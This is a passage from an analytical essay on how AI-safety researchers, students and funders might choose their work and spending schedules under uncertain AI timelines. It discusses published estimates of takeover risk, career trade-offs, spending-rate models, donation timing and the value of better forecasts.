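Both rank 2035 first, and Taylor's reasoning about the first row shows how a middle date can be best. Taylor gives China a 10, 30 or 50 per cent chance of a decisive lead over the rest of the world at the three dates, and thinks such a lead would end in rule by a tiny group about half the time. That contributes 5, 15 and 25 percentage points of risk. Taylor gives the United States an 85, 55 or 35 per cent chance of a similar lead, but the chance of a coup in that case falls from 22 per cent to 10 and then 7, partly because progress would be slower and the world better prepared. That contributes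 about 19, 5.5 and 2.5 points. The American risk falls at later dates while the Chinese risk rises, and their total is lowest at the middle date.

If 2027 and 2035 were equally likely, someone trying to prevent a takeover should prepare for 2027 rather than 2035 only if their work would reduce the risk by at least 29 per cent more in the 2027 case on Taylor's numbers (0.27 / 0.21 = 1.29), or 54 per cent more on MacAskill's (0.068 / 0.044 = 1.54). For example, if they could lower the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case, they would need to lower it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. To prefer 2045 to 2035, they would need to reduce the risk by 58 to 93 per cent more in the 2045 case.

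MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once would pass the test for 2027. Talent would then be scarcer than money, so each extra person would matter a lot. Funders are less likely to pass it, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well with so little time to start projects or train people. If they have until 2035, they can increase their spending gradually. They may also be able to hire AIs as researchers, using as many copies of a good one as the work requires without having to search for candidates. MacAskill and Taylor therefore advise funders to concentrate on dates closer to 2035.

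So their advice for direct workers agrees with Greenblatt's. If direct work reduces the risk three times as much when AI comes early, short timelines are still ahead by a factor of about 2 after dividing by 1.29 or 1.54. The dispute is mostly about funding, people who are not yet ready to contribute, and trajectory work.

For trajectory work, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend long timelines. They think the world is more likely to avoid a takeover if it has longer to prepare, so an improvement to the future is more likely to matter. If the chance of avoiding one is 70 per cent in the 2027 case and 90 per cent in the 2045 case, the same improvement is worth 29 per cent more in the later case. But people may be able to achieve less by then. Many in the safety community now work at or with the leading AI companies, and can raise unusual concerns there, such as whether digital minds might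 be sentient. They would probably have less influence over a government project, and less still over a Chinese one. In this example, losing a quarter of their influence would more than cancel the advantage of a later date.

*P* may also be higher if AI comes soon. Current models learn from human writing, which may make it fairly easy to give them human values, while later systems might learn differently. MacAskill and Taylor consider this the best argument for a higher *P* on short timelines but still think the risk is probably lower on long ones.

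They warn readers not to rely on the estimates of *K*. They initially expected long timelines to give the most valuable futures but changed their minds, partly because they hadn't fully appreciated how much more likely a Chinese lead becomes as timelines lengthen. A slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have led them to rank short timelines first.

The table supports the warning. Its first two rows alone make 2035 only 4 to 6 per cent better than 2027. The rest of the difference comes from the rows about values and reflection, where Taylor's numbers are again only guesses. MacAskill felt particularly unsure about the last row. If Taylor had put the 2027 figures for values and reflection eight points higher, 2027 would have come first. The 29 and 54 per cent thresholds are therefore much less reliable than the general point that a planner should consider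 what kind of future survival would lead to.

### A master's degree weighed four ways

Levin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, applied leverage to the choice of whether to take a two-year master's degree in public policy that makes its holder 40 per cent more effective from 2029 to the end of 2036. With a deadline at the end of 2033, taking the degree is as good as starting a job immediately. The answer changed as Levin replaced the single date with a distribution, then replaced the distribution with a measure of which years matter most, and finally added leverage.

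The degree takes away two years of work, then adds the equivalent of 0.4 years of work in each of the next eight years, or 3.2 in all. If the deadline is uncertain, each year's work is weighted by the probability that the deadline has not yet arrived. The degree is then the better choice if the average of that probability from 2029 to 2036 is more than 62.5 per cent (2/3.2) of its average for 2027 and 2028. When Levin spread the deadline over presidential terms, the degree came out slightly ahead. That result depends on the shape of the distribution, because a constant hazard of a little over 9 per cent a year has the same median but produces a tie.

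If the deadline is likely to come earlier, the degree produces less work than the immediate job. Levin mostly defers to Greenblatt on what AI will be able to do, which gives about a 25 per cent chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and 50 per cent by March 2031. If full automation were the deadline, and the hazard rate stayed the same after 2031, the immediate job would produce about 4.8 years of work and the degree about 4.5.

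But Levin doesn't treat full automation as a deadline, so the next step is to weight each period by the importance of the decisions people will make in it. The table shows rough weights that Greenblatt endorsed in a conversation with Levin, along with the effect of Levin's leverage multipliers.

| Period | Importance of decisions | Leverage multiplier | Product | Share after leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
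| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The products add up to 103.3, and dividing each by that total gives the last column.

Without leverage, a student misses decisions worth 15 points, then gains 40 per cent of the 45 points between 2029 and 2036, or 18 points. The degree comes out 3 points ahead, and Levin describes this as a more decisive win than the previous one. The margin is larger if some of the 15 points belong to the second half of 2026, before either option begins.

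Accounting for leverage reverses the result. The student now misses 44 points and gains only about 17 (40 per cent of 43). Levin compares the choice to fighting a fire, where it is better to arrive immediately with a weaker hose than later with a stronger one.

Levin got the multipliers by "crudely repurposing" the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal Coefficient Giving survey. Levin thinks they may be totally wrong, but that the arguments for larger ratios seem about as good as those for smaller ones. Choosing between the job and the degree doesn't require very precise multipliers. The job is better if the early multiplier exceeds 18/15, or 1.2. If a fifth of the early importance falls before January 2027, the threshold rises to 1.5. The multiplier for the years after 2036 doesn't affect the choice, because the degree has stopped helping by then.

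A better degree could still be worth taking after adjusting for leverage. With an early multiplier of three, it would have to double its holder's effectiveness instead of raising it by 40 per cent. Making the 40 per cent increase permanent would not be enough, since the gain would rise only from 17 points to 23.

The method is also biased towards the degree because it credits work only to the period in which it is done. Somebody who helps to design a new regulator in 2028, for example, may influence its decisions in 2034. If early work often has such lasting effects, missing two years sacrifices more impact than the calculation shows. On the other hand, Greenblatt's importance figures may already reflect how much people can achieve in each period, in which case applying the multipliers counts some of the leverage twice.

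Levin doesn't conclude that nobody should take a master's degree, and isn't sure that the field's current balance of work differs much from the adjusted shares in the table. A degree is also relatively flexible, since if AI doesn't arrive before 2029, the graduate can apply it to whatever the problem has become. Research aimed at a distant deadline is less flexible because the researcher has to guess today what AI development will look like.

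### Why people with the same forecast may choose different work

Delaney gives reasons for acting on short timelines and for acting on long ones, and many of them depend on who is choosing. The reasons for short timelines include neglectedness and predictability, as in Greenblatt's reply, and option value, because it is easier to switch from short timelines to long ones than the reverse.

Suppose 100 researchers face a deadline that is equally likely to be five or ten years away. If they all prepare for the early deadline first, they put 500 researcher-years into it. If that deadline passes without incident, they can all spend the next five years on the later one, which adds up to another 500. If they instead split their time equally for the first five years, they would put 250 researcher-years into the early deadline and 750 into the later one. This is a good reason to do direct work for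 the early deadline first. It doesn't apply to work such as community building, which, as Delaney points out, nobody can rush at the end.

On the other side, Delaney notes that many people in the field are early in their careers and will have much more influence if AI takes longer. Politics may also improve. Someone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to accept AI safety rules may find it more practical to prepare for a later government. Ord told Wiblin that if AI takes long enough to cause mass unemployment first, a promise to slow it down could win votes, and policies that look impossible today might become realistic.

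Delaney finds the reasons to focus on short timelines a bit stronger and suggests targeting roughly the 30th percentile, the date by which AI has a 30 per cent chance of arriving. That date is early 2029 in Kokotajlo's March forecast and about 2033 in Ord's. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic, since in theory people should weigh their impact across all timelines.

Even people who agree on the forecast have reason to focus on different timelines, depending on their position and the type of work. Delaney thinks that people at leading AI companies or in key government posts should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones. Policy inside an AI company can make a difference on very short timelines, Chinese domestic policy matters more on longer ones, and US government policy matters on almost all of them. MacAskill and Taylor give the example of supporting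 a candidate for state office, which makes more sense with a deadline in 2035 or 2045 because the candidate then has time to rise to a more powerful position.

The best choice depends on a person's options as well as their forecast. For example, an employee of an AI company can stay and improve its safety policy, which is worth 9 if the deadline is early and 3 if it is late, or leave to found a training organisation, which is worth nothing if the deadline is early and 6 if it is late. She should stay if the chance of an early deadline is above 25 per cent. A high-school student can take a junior job now, which is worth 1 in either case, or spend years studying, which is worth nothing if the deadline is early and 6 if it is late. He should study unless the chance of an early deadline is above 83 per cent. If both put that chance between 25 and 83 per cent, she should stay and he should study,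 although she appears to believe in short timelines and he in long ones.

People in their position can also ignore much of the news about forecasts. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin says he recorded a video about why experts' timelines had lengthened, but opinion swung back before the video was released. A swing from 40 per cent to 60 per cent and back would not have justified a new plan for either the employee or the student.

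Ord's advice to Wiblin is close to Delaney's. He says people who are well placed to achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare opportunity to build an institution or rise to an influential position over ten years shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first. Greenblatt's advice about "most people" could still be right for a field made up mainly of people like the employee, but it would be poor advice for one made up mainly of students.

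### Which disagreements are about facts?

Much of the dispute concerns facts that nobody can yet establish, such as how many people will be working on AI safety in 2035, whether takeover is more likely if AI comes soon, and how much of today's research will apply to later systems. Ord suspects that specialists already lean too far towards short timelines, while Levin thinks the balance may be about right. Delaney suggests analysing how much of the safety community's effort goes to each timeline, which is easier to establish and would at least show the current balance.

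Some disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. A planner who wants to prevent a takeover but considers all futures without one equally good would use the same *K* for every date. The thresholds of 29 and 54 per cent would then no longer apply, and the planner should prepare for 2027 rather than an equally likely 2035 whenever doing so reduces the risk of takeover more. Someone who cares mainly about reaching a nearly ideal future would need the larger reduction.

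MacAskill's *K* for 2035 is only a quarter of Taylor's, mostly because of the row about values. MacAskill gives some weight to the idea that people's values are good enough only if they already have some sympathy with utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most wellbeing overall. How many such people will hold power is a factual question, but better forecasts of AI won't answer the ethical question of whether only their values are good enough.

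This ethical difference has little effect on which date to choose for takeover work, since 2035 ranks first on both estimates. It matters more for the choice between preventing a takeover and improving what comes afterwards. If *P* is 0.8, then on Taylor's figure for 2035, raising *K* by 0.01 is worth about three times as much as cutting takeover risk by one percentage point. On MacAskill's figure, it is worth about twelve times as much. Unless improving *K* is correspondingly harder, MacAskill's view favours trajectory work, and therefore long timelines.

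Greenblatt says he is most sympathetic to this counterargument. It holds only if a large share of work should go towards better futures and such work has more leverage on long timelines. He currently rejects both claims but is very uncertain about them. A planner who accepts only the first claim should put more effort into better futures, but has no reason yet to prepare for a later deadline.

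## How fast should money be spent, and what is it worth to know the deadline?

Funders can prepare for late deadlines more easily than researchers can, because a fund can stay invested until 2035 but a researcher can't save this year's work until then. The risk of waiting is that AI arrives before the money has done any good. In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer built a model of how much of its money such a funder should spend each year.

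### A fund that buys research and influence

The model has a single funder, who controls all the money for AI safety. The funder can leave it invested, spend it on research (which includes technical knowledge and trained researchers), or spend it on influence, meaning some control over how companies build AI, whether through personal contacts or through laws. If *M* is the fund, *r* is its rate of return, and *x* and *y* are yearly spending on research and influence, then

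d*M*/d*t* = *rM* − *x* − *y*

Spending money quickly is inefficient. A year's gain in research is proportional to *x*^0.3 and its gain in influence to *y*^0.2, where *x* and *y* are the amounts spent on each that year. Doubling the research budget therefore produces only 23 per cent more research that year. Ignoring interest, $100 million spread evenly over ten years buys five times as much research as $100 million spent in one.

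Research goes out of date at 3 per cent a year. Influence fades at 25 per cent a year, because the company that listens to the funder may fall behind its rivals. Both are reasons to buy late. But competition from other groups eventually raises the price of influence to fifty times its 2015 level, which is a reason to buy early.

The research *R* and influence *I* that the funder has built up determine how prepared it is:

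preparedness = (γ*R*^ρ + (1 − γ)*I*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the importance of research relative to influence, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is very low, a funder with excellent research and no influence is hardly prepared at all. If AI arrives at time *t*, the chance of success *Q*(*t*) is an S-shaped function of preparedness at that moment. The funder doesn't know when that will be, so it looks for the spending plan with the highest value of

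∫ *p*(*t*) × *Q*(*t*) × e^(−0.02*t*) d*t*

where *p*(*t*) is the probability density of AI arriving at *t*. The last factor takes off 2 per cent a year for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless.

The table shows the share of the fund to spend each year, averaged over 2022 to 2030.

| Chance of success if AI had arrived in 2022 | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
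|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% (hard) | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer give two figures for the last cell. A later median always lowers the best spending rate, but a harder problem calls for faster spending if AI is likely by 2030 and slower spending if it is likely to take until 2050. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. Cook and Corlouer found that a rich funder should spend to reach the steep part of the curve right away, while a poor one should save until it can reach it. A hard problem puts any funder in the poor one's position, but saving only works if there is time for the money to grow.

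Compared with spending 4 per cent a year for ever, the best plan improved the result by nearly 40 per cent in the easy and medium cases with a 2030 median, but by less than 2 per cent in the hard case with a 2050 median. The AI safety community's actual spending rate was at most 3 per cent. Compared with spending only what the fund earns, the best plan's gain was usually between 5 and 15 per cent. These gains are proportional. With the standard inputs, the discounted chance of success is about 0.32, so a gain of 15 per cent adds about four percentage points.

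A funder who doesn't know which cell of the table applies has less reason to spend quickly. When Cook later varied nearly all the inputs at random, the constant spending rate that did best on average was 4 to 6 per cent a year, close to the 4 per cent benchmark. If the rate could change once, the best plan was to spend about 8 per cent a year until 2030 and 6 per cent afterwards. Both results came from a small number of simulations.

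Cook and Corlouer also built a version in which the funder's stock is capacity, such as people, skills and trust, and the funder chooses how fast to use it up on direct work. With a median AI arrival date of 2030, the best rate is 5 to 10 per cent of capacity a year, and with later medians it is no more than about 3 per cent. Direct work peaks after the year in which AI is most likely to arrive, because capacity is still growing. Suppose AI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in the most likely year and a 4 per cent chance in the next, and capacity grows by 30 per cent in between. If value is proportional to capacity, being ready in the later year is worth slightly more (4 × 1.3 = 5.2, against 5).

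The model leaves out research that other people pay for, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness, especially if AI is far off. If outsiders do a lot of research, the funder's schedule hardly matters. The model also assumes that spending can't delay AI and that better AI doesn't automatically make safety research cheaper. Cook gave each of the model's roughly forty inputs "at least five minutes" of thought, and sometimes no more. A reader who checked the equations thought the approach sound for a funder who controls the whole budget, but found errors large enough to make the numbers unreliable. With several independent funders, each one's best spending rate also depends on what the others do.

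### Newer models and a great deal more money

The model's inputs are now out of date. Cook and Corlouer started the fund at $4 billion, based on estimates of wealth in the effective altruism movement. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed within weeks. The table's first column assumes a median about eight years away, which counted from now is late 2034, roughly midway between the medians that Kokotajlo and Ord gave in March.

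A simpler rule comes from Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, who had put money from a technology job into a charitable fund and wanted to know how fast to give it away. Dickens assumes that the money will be useless once AI transforms the world. If the date were known, Dickens would give the same amount every year, because early gifts can compound and late gifts benefit from better information. If the date is equally likely to be five or ten years away, half the money should follow a five-year plan and half a ten-year plan. That means giving 15 per cent of the original fund in each of the first five years and 5 per cent in each of the next five. In general, the share to give in year *t* is

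Σ *p*(*T*) / *T*, added up over every deadline *T* from year *t* onwards.

With a median of seven years, spending starts at about 20 per cent a year and then falls. The drawback of this hedge is that money may be left unspent when AI arrives. In the example with two dates, a quarter is left if AI arrives after five years.

Dickens leaves out investment returns. A commenter suggested that funds specialising in AI shares might return 50 to 100 per cent a year. Dickens, who assumes a real return of 5 per cent, replied that a few years of very high returns are a poor reason to expect more. The disagreement matters because Kokotajlo's March forecast implies a yearly hazard of 10 to 15 per cent, which is well above Dickens's figure and far below the commenter's.

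The best spending rate also depends on whether money will still be useful after AI arrives. The 2021 essay *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* assumes that if the AI is safe, the funder can spend any leftover money on other good things. Even when the median estimate for AI's arrival is ten years away, the best rate in that model is 5 per cent a year. In an earlier draft, which gave leftover money no value, the funder spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes the whole fund. Two funders who agree about timelines could therefore disagree about how fast to spend if only one expects money to be useful afterwards.

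The field may soon have more money than it can use. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) sketches a scenario in which the money available for AI safety jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, mostly from the OpenAI Foundation and the founders of Anthropic. The 2028 amount alone exceeds Cook and Corlouer's entire starting fund. In this scenario, the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion in 2028 and can't use the full yearly amount until 2033, by which time about $20 billion has accumulated unspent. Kokotajlo's March forecast gives only a 37 per cent chance that the deadline will not come before January 2033, so much of the money could easily arrive before the deadline and still go unused.

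Chuzeville offers this as a scenario, not a forecast. It depends on guesses about what the companies are worth, when their owners can sell shares and how much of the money they will give to AI safety.

### Should a donor give now or wait a year?

If a large increase in funding is coming, a dollar donated today may be worth much more than a dollar donated later. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* (2025) urges AI company shareholders who plan to donate to AI safety to sell shares and give most of the intended amount now, even if they expect the shares to beat the market. Donations made now help organisations grow so they can use later funding. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) adds that new organisations need years to earn policymakers' trust, and that good projects often wait three to six months for a large funder's decision. Its writer, who works in AI safety communications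 and field-building, is more confident about the direction of the effects than their size. One of the opportunities it named, the US midterm elections, has already passed.

A commenter on the 2025 essay raised an easily missed reason to wait, that donors will be wiser in a year, but didn't think it outweighed the case for giving now. Suppose that $1 given to a favourite project today does as much good as $1.70 given to it next year. A donor committed to that project should wait only for a return above 70 per cent. But next year the donor may know of something better, so $1.40 that can go to any project might be worth as much as $1.70 that has to go to the old favourite. In that case, the donor should wait for any return above 40 per cent.

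Waiting keeps this advantage only if the money stays flexible. The commenter had put savings into a fund that could give only to tax-exempt charities, then came to believe that the best opportunities were elsewhere. Others replied that donors learn mainly from what their grants achieve, so a year without grants might teach them little.

### Why a final warning is a reason to spend more beforehand

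Cook and Corlouer also considered the effect of a final warning to the funder, which they call a fire alarm. In their example, a leading company has built the AI but is holding it back for safety, and a less careful rival is about six months behind. They assume the funder can spend only 10 per cent of its money in those six months, because some of the money is tied up and the funder may doubt the alarm is real. The warning still raises the discounted chance of success by 36 per cent. A year's warning, with 20 per cent of the money spent, raises it by 56 per cent.

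The best plan with a warning spends more in the years before the final period, although saving for that period would seem natural. Cook and Corlouer were surprised by this and guessed that a warning works like a larger starting budget. Their assumptions suggest another reason. Research in the final period is proportional to spending to the power 0.05, so doubling the money saved for it produces only 3.5 per cent more research. Doubling the research done beforehand makes the final period 23 per cent more productive, because researchers then have more to build on.

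The sizes of these gains are doubtful. The reader who checked the equations noticed that the value of spending after the alarm, relative to spending before it, depends on the units of money. At $100 million a year, the same research budget buys about 3 times as much before the alarm as after it if the model's unit is millions of dollars, and 100 times as much if it is single dollars. This doesn't affect the main table, which assumes no final warning.

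The model also assumes there are no false alarms. A funder who spends 20 per cent of its remaining money at each alarm has about half left after three false ones. False alarms are a practical worry because forecasters looking at the same evidence in November 2026 disagreed about whether a superhuman AI researcher was likely within about a year.

### What is a better forecast worth?

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, tried to measure how much a funder loses by not knowing the deadline. Cook compared a forecast with a median of 2027 to one with a median of 2039, taken from the forecasting site Metaculus. If a funder is almost certain of the later forecast, then becomes certain of the earlier one and changes its spending to match, it can expect to do about 40 per cent better than if it had kept to its old plan. The opposite correction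 gains about 20 per cent.

It isn't clear which mistake about AI's arrival is worse. Cook's summary and examples suggest that wrongly expecting AI late is worse, but in the same essay's analysis, people who wrongly expect it soon have more to gain from correcting their mistake. Cook was less confident in these results than in the spending rates.

Small changes of opinion hardly matter. Cook found almost no gain when the funder's credence in one forecast changed by less than ten percentage points, and very little when it moved between 40 and 60 per cent. Near the best plan, the loss usually grows with the square of the error. If being completely wrong causes a 40 per cent loss, an error a tenth as large causes a loss of about 0.4 per cent.

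When the choice is between two projects, however, a forecast is worth nothing unless it could change the decision. In the earlier comparison of a training programme with a technical project, training was the better choice at even odds, with an expected value of 15. A funder who could learn the true deadline first would choose the technical project if the deadline was early (worth 8) and training if it was late (worth 30). That averages 19, so learning the deadline is worth 4. A forecast that moved the chance of an early deadline to 40 or 60 per cent would be worth nothing, because training would still be the better choice. A forecast that moved it to 10 or 90 per cent, with equal probability, would be worth about 2.

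People can't know in advance which way a good forecast will move them. In one of Cook's illustrations, a person gives the early forecast a probability of 60 per cent. They expect that more thought will leave this unchanged a quarter of the time, lower it to 20 per cent a quarter of the time, and raise it to 80 per cent half the time, so the average is still 60. If losses follow the square rule, the expected gain from thinking it over is about 2.4 per cent. On the 2022 inputs, that is roughly what another $200 million would add, so a large funder should be willing to pay for the work. But a researcher with five years left who spends six months on the question gives up a tenth of their remaining time for the same expected gain.

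### Can a planner wait and see?

A planner who waits for certainty will probably have time only for hurried measures, as Ord warned in his Forethought essay. But the planner can learn something useful long before becoming certain. The AI Futures Project said that another year of data should narrow its forecasts on average, but that if AI began to look further away, the forecasters might become less certain, because the probability would be spread over more years.

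Forecasts can also change after forecasters become more confident in them. In August 2026, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had reached nearly the same answer using three methods of predicting when coding would be automated. One used the speed-up that AI gives programmers, another used AI companies' revenue, and the third used the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident, although he had guessed the inputs to all three himself. By November, the group had changed its forecasts again because of METR's findings.

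Delaney points out that it is easier to move from short-deadline plans to long-deadline ones than back, which is a reason to do direct work first and see what happens. Forethought agrees that direct work for short timelines builds a research community that can later turn to other problems. But it warns that some work for long timelines would suffer if delayed, and suggests that building up AI safety in China, for example, would probably take a long time.

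Suppose the deadline is equally likely to be 4 or 16 years away, and the planner will learn which at year 4. A twelve-year programme can wait until then and still finish just in time for the later deadline. A fourteen-year programme has to start by year 2, before the planner knows which date is right. Growth loses value with any delay. In the capacity model with *g* = 0.25, a movement that starts building four years late is 37 per cent as large at every later date as it would have been if it had started on time.

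### When the remaining time grows

In that example, the expected wait starts at 10 years and shrinks to 6 just before year 4. If year 4 passes and nothing happens, only the later deadline is left, and the wait jumps to 12 years, longer than it was at the start.

Early-stage work regains its value at the same moment. Suppose a training programme takes five years and then produces 2 units of value a year until the deadline. If it starts today, its expected value is 11, because there is an even chance of eleven useful years. That value falls to 7 if the programme starts just before year 4, but rises to 14 if it starts just after. A planner who rejected the programme in year 3 because time was short could therefore be right to start it in year 5. This is also why the best plan in the earlier example with these two dates returned to building capacity after year 4.

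The expected remaining time doesn't need a sudden jump to grow. If *m* is the expected wait and *h* is the hazard rate, then for as long as the deadline hasn't arrived,

d*m*/d*t* = *hm* − 1

Each year that passes without the deadline arriving takes a year off the expected wait, but it also rules out the earliest dates, which lengthens the wait. The expected wait grows overall whenever *hm* is above 1. If the hazard is constant, *hm* is 1 and the expected wait stays the same.

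One of the distributions that Dickens uses for when AI will arrive has a median of seven years, a minimum of three and a long tail of late dates. If AI hasn't arrived by year 3, there is an even chance that it will take at least another four years. That wait rises to eight years if it hasn't arrived by year 6, and to twelve if it hasn't arrived by year 9. These figures assume that no other news comes in, but for AI there is plenty. Dickens recommends recalculating before each donation, partly because the fact that AI hasn't arrived is itself evidence.

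Kokotajlo's forecasts show both effects. According to the AI Futures Project, in January 2025 his median date for AI that matches top experts was 2027, about two and a half years away. A year later it was December 2030, almost five years away. By April 2026, the project had moved that median about a year and a half earlier, to a little over three years away.

A group using the capacity model with *g* = 0.25 should do direct work when fewer than four years remain and build capacity when more remain. If it had treated each of Kokotajlo's medians as a known deadline, it would have been doing direct work in January 2025, building capacity in January 2026 and doing direct work again by April. In January 2026, with 4.9 years left, the best plan would have produced only about 2 per cent more than direct work throughout, or about six weeks' work. If changing everyone's jobs twice would have lost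 more work than that, the group should have ignored the new median.

Planners can also react too slowly. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable, and that it then had to catch up. In the capacity model, the loss from turning to direct work two years late is twice the loss from doing so two years early, so planners should respond faster to news that the deadline is closer than to news that it has moved away.
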